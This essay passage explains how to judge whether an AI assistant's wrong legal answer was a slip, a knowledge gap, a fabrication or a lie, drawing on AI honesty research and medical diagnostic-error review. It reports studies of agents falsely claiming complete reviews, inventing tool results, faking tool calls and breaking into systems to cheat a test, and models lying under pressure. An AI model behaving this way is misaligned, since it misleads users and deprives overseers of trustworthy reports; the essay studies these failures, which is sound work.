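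The reviewer should decide explicitly whether to test the model with thinking, which adds no outside information but can bring out a fact that the model misses when it answers directly. If the deployed assistant ran without thinking, the reviewer should test both settings and report the results separately. A right answer that appears only with thinking shows that the model could produce the rule, but not in the setting the deployer gave the tenant.

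Cost is not a good reason to keep the test short. Calderon and colleagues put the cost of running their whole benchmark on a leading model at about $500, or less than 25 cents per fact.

### Right by luck

A longer test also makes a lucky right answer more likely. Notice periods come in only a few common lengths. If a model with no knowledge of the rule picks at random among 14, 30, 60 and 90 days, the probability that it outputs the correct "60 days" at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.94. Classifying an error as a slip after one right answer would therefore mislabel almost every such knowledge gap.

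Even the three right answers in the example prove little on their own, because a model guessing among those four periods would get three or more right in nearly half of all ten-question tests.

So a reviewer needs a comparison. The reviewer could ask the model the same ten questions about a state where the law requires 30 days. If it answers "60 days" just as often, its right answers for the tenant's state were probably luck. The reviewer could also ask for a harder-to-guess detail of the same rule, such as an exception or the section of the act. Researchers avoid the problem by choosing their questions, as Calderon and colleagues did when they screened out facts with easily guessed answers, but a reviewer has to work with the question the tenant asked.

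In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in an experiment. They started a model's reply with the first token of the correct answer (a token is a word or part of one) and let the model finish. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on questions whose answers were longer than one token.

That result may overstate the model's hidden knowledge, because the first token is itself a clue. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing it. Sok and colleagues therefore paired questions of the same type and also tested each question with the opening of the other's answer, choosing openings that the model had rated about equally likely. In the four models they tested this way, the wrong opening changed the answer about as often as the right one did.

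The models continued the correct opening with more confidence than the wrong one in 60 to 67 percent of questions, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Across thousands of questions, this is good evidence of some stored knowledge, but it is far too weak to show that a model had stored one particular rule.

### What the model's internal states can add

Behavioural tests can also miss knowledge that a model has. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such knowledge inside three small open models. They used about 1,700 questions with answers that are hard to guess, such as a person's spouse or a singer's record label, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question.

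Gekhman and colleagues then scored the candidate answers in two ways. External scores used only the model's output probabilities, such as how likely it is to write a particular answer. The internal score came from a simple classifier that uses the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, to predict whether an answer is correct. They trained the classifier on other questions so that it could not memorise the test answers.

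For each question, they formed every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher:

K = correctly ordered pairs / all pairs

A value of 1 means every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one. The internal score showed more knowledge than any external score in all three models. The average relative difference was 40 percent, ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma.

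In 9 percent of the questions, the internal score ranked the correct answer above all the incorrect ones, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 tries. This is the most awkward result for a re-elicitation test, because a reviewer with ten paraphrases would almost certainly record those cases as gaps in knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues repeated a single wording, so paraphrases might have elicited some of these answers, but persistent failure still does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

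Others doubt that hidden states are such a good guide to the truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on something it learned, not whether its answer is correct. When a wrong answer rested on a strong learned association, the model produced it through nearly the same internal steps as a right one. If the training data often put "30 days" next to "notice", the hidden states behind the tenant's wrong answer could look like those of ordinary recall.

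Simhi and colleagues trained classifiers to sort a model's answers into correct answers, errors made despite having the knowledge, and errors from missing knowledge. The classifiers were right about 50 to 70 percent of the time, depending on how the researchers had provoked the errors. That is better than the 33 percent expected from guessing, but too low for deciding a complaint.

Another obstacle is that only the developer can read a closed model's hidden states. For now, internal evidence is mainly useful for questioning confident claims that a model never learned something.

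### Facts, versions and tasks beyond the test

The high encoding rates that Calderon and colleagues found apply to Wikipedia, which they chose because developers very probably train on it. A knowledge gap is much more plausible from the start for facts that rarely or never appear in public text, such as the details of a town's rent ordinance, a deployer's internal policy or a law passed last month.

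Dates can sometimes settle the question without any test. If the legislature introduced the 60-day rule after the developer finished collecting training data, the model cannot have learned it as current law. A right answer would then come from luck, a document the assistant retrieved, or an earlier proposal for the same rule. An older rule that appears on many public websites is probably in the training data, but only the developer can confirm that.

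Testing another model is a poor substitute, and a successor may also have learned more since. Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of models from different companies. Of the questions that at least one model in a pair reliably answered, both reliably answered about 80 percent in one question set and about 60 percent in the other. The errors that the models made despite knowing the answer overlapped by only 10 to 36 percent. Two versions of one model may have more in common.

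Testing whether the model had the knowledge is even harder after a long task. The three procedures all use short questions with short answers and no tools. Suppose an agent spends two hours on the tenant's dispute, searches dozens of pages, writes to the landlord and states the wrong notice period in the letter. Nobody can simply rerun that task, because the landlord has already replied, some pages have changed, and a small difference early on can lead the agent to take different steps.

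If the logs are complete, a developer can restore the agent's full context from just before the faulty step and repeat only that step. The developer should also ask the model the same question without the rest of the task. If the model then answers correctly but repeats the error whenever it gets the original context, something in that context is probably misleading it. In Simhi and colleagues' experiment with wrong examples, errors already in the conversation were enough to make models fail on questions they otherwise answered correctly.

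The tenant's assistant needs the same pair of tests on a smaller scale, with and without its document store. Testing the model alone would show only what it learned in training, but the tenant relied on the whole product. An outdated handbook in the store could make the product fail every time, even if the model alone states the rule correctly.

### "The model did not know"

These findings weaken the developer's defence that the model did not know the answer, at least for well-documented facts and strong models. In Calderon and colleagues' test, recall failures accounted for more than 70 percent of GPT-5.2's errors, and for a larger share in stronger models. Missing knowledge is now the less likely explanation for a wrong answer about a fact with a long public record, though it used to be a reasonable first guess. A developer who offers that explanation should have to support it with a test.

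A model can also know the relevant facts and fail to use them. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models answered questions about scientists by choosing between two candidates, and were asked separately about the two facts that decide the choice. One Claude setting got both facts right in 76 percent of cases, but still chose the wrong candidate in 19 percent of those. Those errors made up 61 percent of all its wrong choices. Getting both facts wrong accounted for at most 5.5 percent of errors.

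In the tenant example, too, a model might state the notice rule correctly when asked for it but misapply it when the tenant mentions a monthly lease and a rent increase in the same message. A reviewer should therefore ask about the rule on its own as well as rephrase the whole question.

If the defence passes an agreed test, the developer can say only that this version of the model, under these settings, answered none of a stated number of equivalent questions correctly. That would support the knowledge-gap label for "30 days", but it would not explain why the assistant stated a number without any warning, or where the regulation came from.

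## Deciding whether an output is a fabrication

Suppose the developer runs the agreed test and the model gets the notice period wrong under every wording. The tenant can accept that result and still call the reply a fabrication, because the assistant could have written that it didn't know.

Models that lack the same knowledge differ widely in how often they answer anyway. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports how 57 models responded to questions about 200 invented species names, using a prompt that allowed "NA" for an unknown species. The share of replies that classified an invented species as if it were real ranged from 0.5 percent for GPT-5 nano to 92 percent for Llama 3.2 3B. Knowledge of the species can't explain this range, because no model could know anything about species that don't exist.

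Fabrication can accompany a slip as well as a gap, and either can occur without it:

| | Fabrication | No fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The assistant can name the real act but cited an invented regulation this time | The assistant usually answers "60 days" but wrote "30 days" this time, citing the real act |
| Knowledge gap | The assistant never names the right act and cited an invented regulation | The assistant always gives the neighbouring state's 30-day rule and cites that state's real act |

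If a complaint form accepts only one label, reviewers have to choose between recording an error's cause and recording its content. An engineer may then tick "knowledge gap" and a complaints officer "fabrication", even though they agree on the facts. Asking about cause and content separately removes that disagreement, but reviewers still have to decide what counts as a fabrication, and the terms researchers use don't help them much.

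### Hallucination, confabulation, fabrication

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", which is again too broad to separate the number from the regulation. A survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), *Large Language Models Hallucination*, divides factual errors into fabrications, which nobody can verify against the real world, and contradictions of known facts. The regulation would then be a fabrication and "30 days" a contradiction, which seems about right. But the categories overlap. The survey's example of a contradiction is an answer that Jeddah is the capital of Saudi Arabia, and its example of a fabrication is an answer that Sarah Collins was the first person to travel to Mars, in 2022. The Mars answer also contradicts a known fact, since nobody has been there.

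"Confabulation" is worse, because researchers use it in nearly opposite ways. It comes from medicine, where it describes patients who fill gaps in memory with false accounts without intending to deceive. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues apply it to answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is a model that sometimes names the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar but wrong one. Kim and colleagues, whose paper shares a coauthor with that one (Yarin Gal of the University of Oxford), apply the word to errors that persist through every rewording, so they would not call the sotorasib error a confabulation.

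The table shows how the definitions would sort three sets of answers to the tenant's question. It is slightly simplified, because Farquhar and colleagues repeat one wording of a question, while Kim and colleagues vary the wording.

| Answers, in days (60 is correct) | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Working definition used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 60, 60, 30 | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Slip |
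| 30, 30, 30, 30 | Consistent error, not a confabulation | Confabulation | Knowledge gap |
| 14, 30, 90, 45 | Confabulation | Confabulation | Knowledge gap |

*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats "fabrication" as another name for confabulation and attributes both to a lack of knowledge. Because that definition includes the cause, a reviewer who adopted it could not classify an error as both a fabrication and a slip.

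Researchers also disagree about whether a hedged answer can be a hallucination. Kim and colleagues argue that it can't, because "I'm not sure, but maybe 30 days" warns the reader, unlike a flat "30 days". They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35 percent defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and 23 percent treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating uncertainty. They then surveyed 24 researchers who were first authors on such papers. Of these, 23 said researchers should keep hallucination and uncertainty apart, and 4 said their own work had done so.

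Twenty-four people are a small sample, but the mismatch means that a published "hallucination rate" may count replies in which the assistant openly admitted doubt. Neither a deployer nor a tenant can therefore use that rate to show how often an assistant makes things up.

### Does the cited source exist?

The reviewer can begin by searching for the regulation in the official register. The search should also cover repealed and draft regulations and those of neighbouring states, since the assistant may have cited a real rule from the wrong place or year.

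Reviewers need a convention for citations that are nearly right. If the assistant wrote "section 14(2)" and the rule is in section 14(3) of the same act, the details still identify one real source, so the citation is inaccurate but not fabricated. If the details match no source, or match several equally badly, the reviewer should record a fabrication. A citation of a real regulation that has nothing to do with notice periods is not a fabrication under this test, although what the assistant attributed to it is false.

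### Does the log contain the claimed action?

Suppose the assistant had added, "I checked this against the state register." A reviewer could confirm or refute that sentence from the product's log of tool calls, but not from anything in a library.

In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model had claimed to take actions it never took. Newer models also do this. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked agents built on twelve models to review collections of files, such as a software repository or a set of mathematical proofs. Every collection was small enough for the models to process, and the prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped their review. The researchers compared each final report with the log.

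The researchers used a generous standard, counting a file as covered if a single line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. Their reports explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8 percent of these incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5 percent, and disclosed it in only 19.6 percent. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the planted defects, compared with 32 percent for runs that covered every file.

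The researchers adjusted these demanding tasks until the behaviour appeared, so the rates don't apply to agents in general. But the method is a good model for reviewers. Smyth and colleagues check only whether the log contradicts the report and infer nothing about intent.

Their results also show why a reviewer should separate false claims from silence. Among incomplete runs, Claude Opus 5 explicitly claimed a full review in 59 percent and stayed silent about the gap in none. Grok 4.6 explicitly claimed a full review in only 10 percent but stayed silent in 66 percent. If only explicit claims count as fabrications, Grok looks far better, although it misled its users more often. Silence about unfinished work needs its own entry because a model that omits the gap isn't presenting a nonexistent action as real.

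When a model's report doesn't match the log, the software around the model may be partly responsible. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examines runs with wrong results in which agents reported the output of tools they had never used. In 462 of 469 such runs with proprietary models, the model had written both a tool request and a final answer in a single response. The surrounding software prioritized the final answer and ended the run before the tool could start, so the answer contained the result the model had predicted. The way tools are connected can also affect how often a model calls them. One open model called its tools in 61 percent of runs with this software and in 93.5 percent with its native interface. If the tenant's assistant had reported a register search that never ran, the reviewer would have to examine the deployer's software as well as the model.

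The log can also be false. Smyth and colleagues describe an incident, investigated by the evaluation group METR, in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected a grader to inspect their logs, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A reviewer should therefore rely on records that the agent can't write to, such as the register's own access log.

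When a tool fails, for example because a register is offline, an assistant can honestly report the failure or supply a plausible entry, which looks dishonest. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that ordinary benchmarks give both replies the same score because neither contains the right answer. *AgentDecept* (2026) addresses this by scoring misleading reports separately from failures that the agent reports honestly.

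Most of this evidence depends on expert reviewers or on a model acting as judge. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines papers written by AI research agents, found no earlier study comparing such verdicts, claim by claim, with labels from people who couldn't see the verdicts. In Smyth and colleagues' study, a program identified which files the agent had opened, but a model still decided whether the report claimed a full review.

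### Did the model have any basis for the claim?

The 30-day notice period is harder to classify than the regulation. Such a rule "does not exist" in the tenant's state, so a literal reading of the working definition would make it a fabrication. By the same reasoning, every false statement would be a fabrication, and the word would mean only "wrong". Existence is a workable test for sources, events and actions, but for an ordinary fact such as a notice period, it is more useful to ask whether the model had any basis for what it wrote.

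The reviewer should first check the retrieved documents, tool results and tenant's messages that were available to the assistant. If an outdated handbook among them gives 30 days, the assistant had a basis for the number, so the error is a false statement but not a fabrication.

If the handbook also contains the nonexistent regulation, the reply still meets the definition because it presents an imaginary source as real, but the assistant did not invent it. The label "Fabrication, copied from the handbook" records both facts and shows that the document store needs fixing. A similar problem arises when agents delegate work. A main agent may report a full review because a subordinate agent reported one, and Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on such claims without checking them.

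A basis may also lie in the training data, which outsiders can't search. Here the spread of repeated answers provides indirect evidence, and Farquhar and colleagues measure it with what they call semantic entropy. They sample ten answers to a question and group those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "30 days" and "the landlord must give thirty days' notice" count as one meaning. In the simpler version of the method, which needs only the text of the answers, pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, and the entropy is

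H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If all ten answers mean 30 days, H is 0. If four give 30 days, three give 60, two give 90 and one gives 14, H is about 1.28, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four groups.

Widely varying answers suggest that the model had little basis for "30 days" and was guessing. Because the assistant presented the guess as law, the number would then also be a fabrication. If the model keeps answering "30 days", that suggests it had learned something, perhaps the neighbouring state's rule, though a model can also repeat an invention consistently.

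This evidence is too weak to decide a complaint on its own. Farquhar and colleagues tested the measure on 30 combinations of question sets and open models, most of which are now very old. A randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for a measure that ignores meaning. By design, the method can't detect errors that a model makes consistently. It also depends on how it groups answers. In one case, it counted "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and wrongly signalled a confabulation.

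### Did the reply signal doubt?

A hedge weakens a claim only if it covers that claim. "I think it's 30 days, under Regulation 12" expresses doubt about the number but not the regulation. A standing notice that "answers may contain errors" doesn't count as a hedge on a particular claim, because it appears beside correct answers too.

Şenol, Bernard and Liu built a measure on this distinction in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026). They gave models 3,000 questions that the models should not have been able to answer reliably, including questions about invented entities and events after their training. They sorted the replies into abstentions, hedged answers, confident correct answers and confident wrong ones, without claiming anything about what happened inside the model. Their combined score, which also reflects how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy,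 ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 across 14 models. Nearly all the models did well at finding information in a supplied document, so poor reading doesn't explain the range.

Models are much more likely to express uncertainty when prompted to. When Kim and colleagues tested two small models with instructions to give only the answer, 36 percent of the errors were confident under every condition and never corrected. When they added one instruction, to say "I don't know" if uncertain, that share fell to 4 percent and expressed uncertainty rose from 2 to 32 percent.

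That result is easy to misuse in a dispute, because a single admission of doubt can move an uncorrected error into Kim and colleagues' separate category for uncertainty. A developer could rerun the tenant's question, invite the model to express doubt, get an "I don't know", and argue that the model had been uncertain all along. Only the original wording counts for this test, because the tenant never saw the later reply.

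### Did the model have grounds to reject what it wrote?

Some users go beyond alleging fabrication and claim that the model "knew" its answer was false. Honesty tests are designed to make that claim measurable by comparing a model's statements in different settings.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that contradicts one's own belief, intending someone to accept it as true. Each of its 1,500 examples has a prompt that gives the model a reason to state something false, such as a request to write a press statement for an organisation with something to hide. The researchers also ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions when the question has a yes-or-no answer. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. Another model extracts the position taken in each reply, and a program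 compares the position taken under pressure with the belief.

A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief. An evasive reply doesn't count, and neither does a false statement on a matter where the model's neutral answers are inconsistent, because the model then has "no belief" to contradict. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automated ones 86.4 percent of the time. Among early 2025 models, the share of lies ranged from 27 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

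In the tenant's case, this method alone can't distinguish a lie from a slip. If the model wrote "30 days" to the tenant but consistently answers "60 days" to neutral questions, its statement contradicts its belief, which could happen in either case. Ren and colleagues can treat the contradiction as a lie because they wrote the motive into the prompt, and they acknowledge that they don't check for intent separately. A reviewer would need similar evidence of pressure in the record. Suppose the deployer sells the assistant to landlords and its system prompt includes an instruction to favour short notice periods. If the model answers "30 days" with that instruction and "60 days" without it, the case resembles the ones in the benchmark. Without any such pressure, "slip" is the better label.

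If a model is proven not to have known a number, its output may still be a fabrication, but the model was not lying about the number, because it had no stable answer for the output to contradict.

The reviewer can also ask the model in a fresh conversation whether the regulation exists. The reviewer should ask about real regulations as well, because if the model answers no every time, its answer about this one is uninformative.

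A charge of fabrication is easiest to support when the model misreports its own actions. If an agent falsely claims to have read a file, the record of its tool calls is in its context, so a reviewer can show that it had grounds to reject the claim without establishing what it believed. The model's written reasoning sometimes adds evidence of deception, though not proof. Halstead and Westover, who studied OpenAI's o3-mini, note that when a model claims to have completed a task beyond its abilities, it can be unclear whether the cause is hallucination, a tendency to please the user or deliberate deception. With certain difficult requests, they often found what they describe as intentional deception in the model's reasoning.

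### Whether the word should imply intent

Some critics argue that "lie" and "fabrication" attribute a motive to software that may have none. Others object that even "hallucination" makes models seem too human, and Farquhar and colleagues concede that such metaphors need care. Using a stronger word can also weaken a user's complaint. If the tenant accuses the assistant of lying, the developer can reply that a program has no intentions, and they end up arguing about that instead of the invented regulation.

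The opposite complaint is that mild words understate the developer's responsibility. "Hallucination" suggests a symptom the model suffers from, and doesn't convey that a company's product generated a false legal source and presented it as real. Şenol and colleagues write that a model which cites a nonexistent statute with apparent authority is "actively deceptive in the audit-relevant sense". They also cite the writer DeVilling, who calls such a model a "polite liar" and blames training that rewards sounding sincere over having evidence. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which about 40 percent of researchers preferred "fabrication" to the alternatives.

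"Fabrication" seems defensible as long as it describes only the output, because it then accuses no one and says only that the regulation doesn't exist. "Lie" requires the further evidence that honesty tests are designed to provide, which nobody has in the tenant's case. Avoiding the word "lie" doesn't excuse the developer, because a company can build a product that invents sources without any person or machine intending it.

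### Scoring that rewards guessing

The most developed account of how that happens is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. They asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. They compare this to a student bluffing in an exam and trace it to two stages of training.

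In the initial stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Some facts in that text follow patterns, such as spelling, and others are arbitrary, such as birthdays. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves, under simplifying assumptions, that the error rate on arbitrary facts after this stage should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. A model would be at similar risk of getting an obscure local rent rule wrong.

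Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model would be right about the notice period with probability p. Guessing then earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing scores better whenever p is above zero. Developers use such scores to choose between models, which favors models that guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini on a set of factual questions, although more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by abstaining.

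Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs L points, guessing earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only if

p > L / (1 + L)

If a wrong answer loses 3 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent likely to be right. A model guessing at random among four notice periods would average 0.25 − 0.75 × 3, or −2 points, so it would do better to abstain.

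False claims about actions may have a similar explanation. OpenAI attributed such claims by o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that only looked successful, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. That doesn't seem to have solved the problem, since the later GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested gave misleading accounts of their coverage in 93.6 percent of incomplete reviews. Smyth and colleagues consider reward for apparent success a plausible cause, but they did not test it.

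If these accounts are right, fabrication is partly a result of design. Kalai and colleagues call hallucination an unintended outcome of training objectives and evaluation incentives, but an unintended outcome may still be avoidable. In the test with invented species, GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in its family, almost always declined to classify them, so a model doesn't need to be large to avoid fabricating an answer.

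Changing the score may be less effective than explicitly giving the model the option to abstain. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the proposed remedy on small open models. With the stated threshold at 75 percent, the models abstained on 20 percent of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the figure rose to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent changed abstention by less than one percentage point.

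Deployers can add such a line to a system prompt without retraining the model, so a reviewer can rerun the tenant's question with and without it to see whether the assistant would have declined to answer. However, when Moon told the same models never to abstain, they answered between 35 and 61 percent of the questions correctly. An assistant that responded to the line as these models did would rarely invent a regulation, but it would also turn away many tenants whose questions it could have answered.

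## Reviewing cases independently: what medicine learned from diagnostic errors

Several of the tests described so far depend on a reviewer's judgement about whether a paraphrase was fair, whether an old handbook gave the assistant a basis for "30 days", or whether a hedge covered the claim next to it. The reviewer usually knows that the tenant lost money, and has often read what the developer and the deployer say about the case. Physicians who review missed diagnoses work under similar conditions, and some have measured how much those conditions distort reviewers' judgements.

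### A missed opportunity

In medicine, a diagnosis can turn out wrong without being an error. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* (Zwaan and Singh, 2015) describes a patient with a cough and a temperature of 37.9°C whom a physician sends home with a diagnosis of influenza. Two days later the fever has risen, and a second physician orders an X-ray and finds pneumonia. The first physician made an error if they missed an abnormal sound in the lungs, but not if there was nothing to hear yet and the disease developed after a reasonable diagnosis.

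Singh defines a diagnostic error as any missed opportunity to make a correct or timely diagnosis from the available evidence, whether or not the patient was harmed. Graber and colleagues judge a diagnosis against more definitive information that emerges later, while Schiff and colleagues count any failure in the diagnostic process that leads to a wrong, missed or delayed diagnosis. Zwaan and Singh note that these different definitions make error rates hard to compare between studies.

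Singh's definition fits the tenant's case well. If the tenant named the state and the assistant had retrieved the current act, the assistant missed an opportunity to answer "60 days". If the legislature had changed the rule that morning and no document yet contained the new one, "30 days" would still be wrong in law, but the assistant would have missed only the opportunity to mention the date of its information. A reviewer should therefore record separately whether the answer was wrong and whether the assistant missed an opportunity.

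### Sorting errors by class and by step

In 2005 Graber, Franklin and Gordon divided diagnostic errors into no-fault, system-related and cognitive errors. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each: a disease that presents unusually, an unavailable test, and a physician who misinterprets a result. The tenant's wrong number could be any of the three. If the rule had changed that morning, the error would be no-fault. If the deployer's document store contained an outdated handbook, it would be system-related. If the model had the right act in its context but misread it, the error would be something like a cognitive one.

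Reviewers use the DEER taxonomy (Diagnostic Error Evaluation and Research) to identify which step in a diagnosis failed. The steps include taking the patient's history, examining the patient, ordering and interpreting tests, weighing the possible diagnoses and following up. In one of Marx and colleagues' cases, a patient arrived with a fever and a red, swollen leg with blood-filled blisters. The team diagnosed a common skin infection, and when the patient got worse overnight, they suspected a blood clot in the lungs. By morning the patient needed emergency surgery for necrotizing fasciitis, an infection that destroys tissue. The reviewers recorded that the team had misinterpreted an examination finding, given too much weight to a competing diagnosis, and failed to consider the right one or recognise the urgency.

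Some of these entries are easier to observe than others. Anyone reading the notes can see that the right diagnosis is missing from the list, but "too much weight" is an inference about how the team was thinking. Reviewers could select as many failure points as they needed and recorded an average of 6.7 contributing factors per error.

An equivalent list for the tenant's assistant might be reading the question, searching, choosing a document, reading it, writing the answer and citing a source. A reviewer with complete logs could check most of these steps without a theory of what the model was "thinking".

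### The Safer Dx instrument in use

Safer Dx is a questionnaire for reviewing patient records for diagnostic errors. *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors* (Al-Mutairi, Meyer and colleagues, 2016) describes the first version, in which reviewers answered eleven questions about the record before judging whether there was an error, all on a scale from 1 to 6. Reviewers considered, for example, whether the patient's history pointed to a diagnosis that nobody considered, or whether someone misinterpreted the test results. They also considered whether the patient gave incomplete or incorrect information, which is similar to a deployer's claim that the user was at fault.

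To test the instrument, a physician used it on 389 patient records without knowing that earlier reviewers had found errors in 129 of them. The physician agreed with the earlier reviewers on 84 percent of the records, identifying 71 percent of the errors and clearing 90 percent of the other records. Accuracy here is agreement with the earlier reviewers, and Al-Mutairi and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers in their previous work had reached only fair agreement despite extensive training. A second physician assessed 30 of the records and agreed with the first physician on 83 percent of them and with the earlier reviewers on 73 percent. Some of the instrument's apparent mistakes may therefore be the earlier reviewers' mistakes, and there was no way to tell which from the records.

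Marx and colleagues used a revised version with 13 items and a scale from 1 to 7. Two specialists in internal medicine practised on five patients and then separately reviewed the records of 347 people admitted to five Swiss hospitals. They read each record in chronological order, beginning with what the staff knew at admission. For the last item, they rated whether the staff had missed an opportunity. A rating of 5 or more meant an error, 3 or 4 meant "unsure", and 2 or less meant no error. The reviewers took disagreements and unsure cases to a meeting with senior colleagues.

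The two reviewers found errors in 52 patients, or 15 percent. Before any discussion, they had agreed on 86 percent of all patients, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.43 because most of that agreement was about patients with no error, and chance alone would have produced much of it. Both had independently found an error in just 18 patients. They had disagreed on 48 others, and after meeting to discuss them, they classified 32 as errors, which made up most of the final 52.

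*Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* (Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result from general practice in England. Pairs of trained reviewers read the notes of 2,064 consultations and classified each as having no new diagnosis, an accurate new diagnosis or a missed opportunity. Overall kappa was 0.63, higher than in most comparable studies. But of the 207 consultations in which at least one reviewer saw a missed opportunity, both reviewers saw one in only 35, or 17 percent.

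After the pairs discussed these cases, at least one reviewer still considered 105 of them missed opportunities, and both reviewers agreed on 89 of those. Discussion clearly produces agreement, but it may not lead to the right answer, because one reviewer may simply defer to the other. The same practitioner, with more than 30 years' experience, was the first reviewer in every pair.

### Knowing how the case ended

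Reviewers who know about a bad outcome tend to see more error in what led up to it. Zwaan and Singh point out that this hindsight bias affects anyone who judges a diagnosis in retrospect, because the correct diagnosis then looks more probable than it did at the time.

*Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known experiment on this in diagnosis, a web survey completed by 37 physicians from a society devoted to improving diagnosis. Each physician read eight accounts of how a colleague had worked up a case and picked out the cognitive biases from a list. Cognitive biases are systematic distortions in reasoning, such as settling on a diagnosis too early. The outcome implied that the diagnosis was correct in half of the cases and wrong in the other half. The reasoning that led to the diagnosis was the same in both versions of a case.

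Participants found an average of 1.75 biases when the outcome implied a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it implied an incorrect one. They reported individual biases between 73 and 125 percent more often when the outcome implied an incorrect diagnosis. Jason Frank's fuller summary, which the study's coauthor Sherbino posted as *#KeyLIMEPodcast 109*, reports that 8 percent of participants saw a diagnostic error when the outcome implied a correct diagnosis and 60 percent did when it implied an incorrect one.

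The physicians also failed to agree on which biases were present. Agreement on individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, which is close to chance. These physicians had a special interest in diagnostic error, so they should have been among the people best able to recognise a bias in a written case. With so little agreement, a reviewer who names the bias behind a missed diagnosis is mostly reporting a personal impression.

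Croskerry and Campbell (2021), in *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure*, are more optimistic. They analysed 30 real emergency cases in depth, looking at working conditions and gaps in knowledge as well as biases, and they argue that experiments leave out the context of a diagnosis. That is a fair objection to short written cases, but they selected cases they already knew to be diagnostic errors, so the effect that Zwaan and colleagues measured could have influenced their analysis.

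Comparing good and bad endings can't show which of the two distorts the judgement. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) added a group that learned no outcome. They asked 191 Dutch physicians to rate the care in four written cases and randomly varied the ending. The table gives the percentage who considered the care adequate in three of the cases.

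| Case | Bad outcome | Outcome hidden | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 44 | 84 | 88 |
| Trauma | 9 | 31 | 43 |
| Chest pain | 5 | 8 | 24 |

In the abdominal pain case, nearly all of the effect came from the bad outcome, which made care that most physicians otherwise accepted look inadequate. The chest pain case was designed to show poor care, and a good outcome led three times as many physicians to excuse it. Physicians gave the fourth case, a headache with excellent care, similar ratings whatever the outcome. Hindsight seems to affect ratings least when the quality of the care is obvious.

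Both distortions could affect a review of the tenant's case. A reviewer who knows the tenant overpaid rent may find fault with every step the assistant took. If the tenant had noticed the error in time and lost nothing, the same reviewer might accept a reply that cited a nonexistent regulation.

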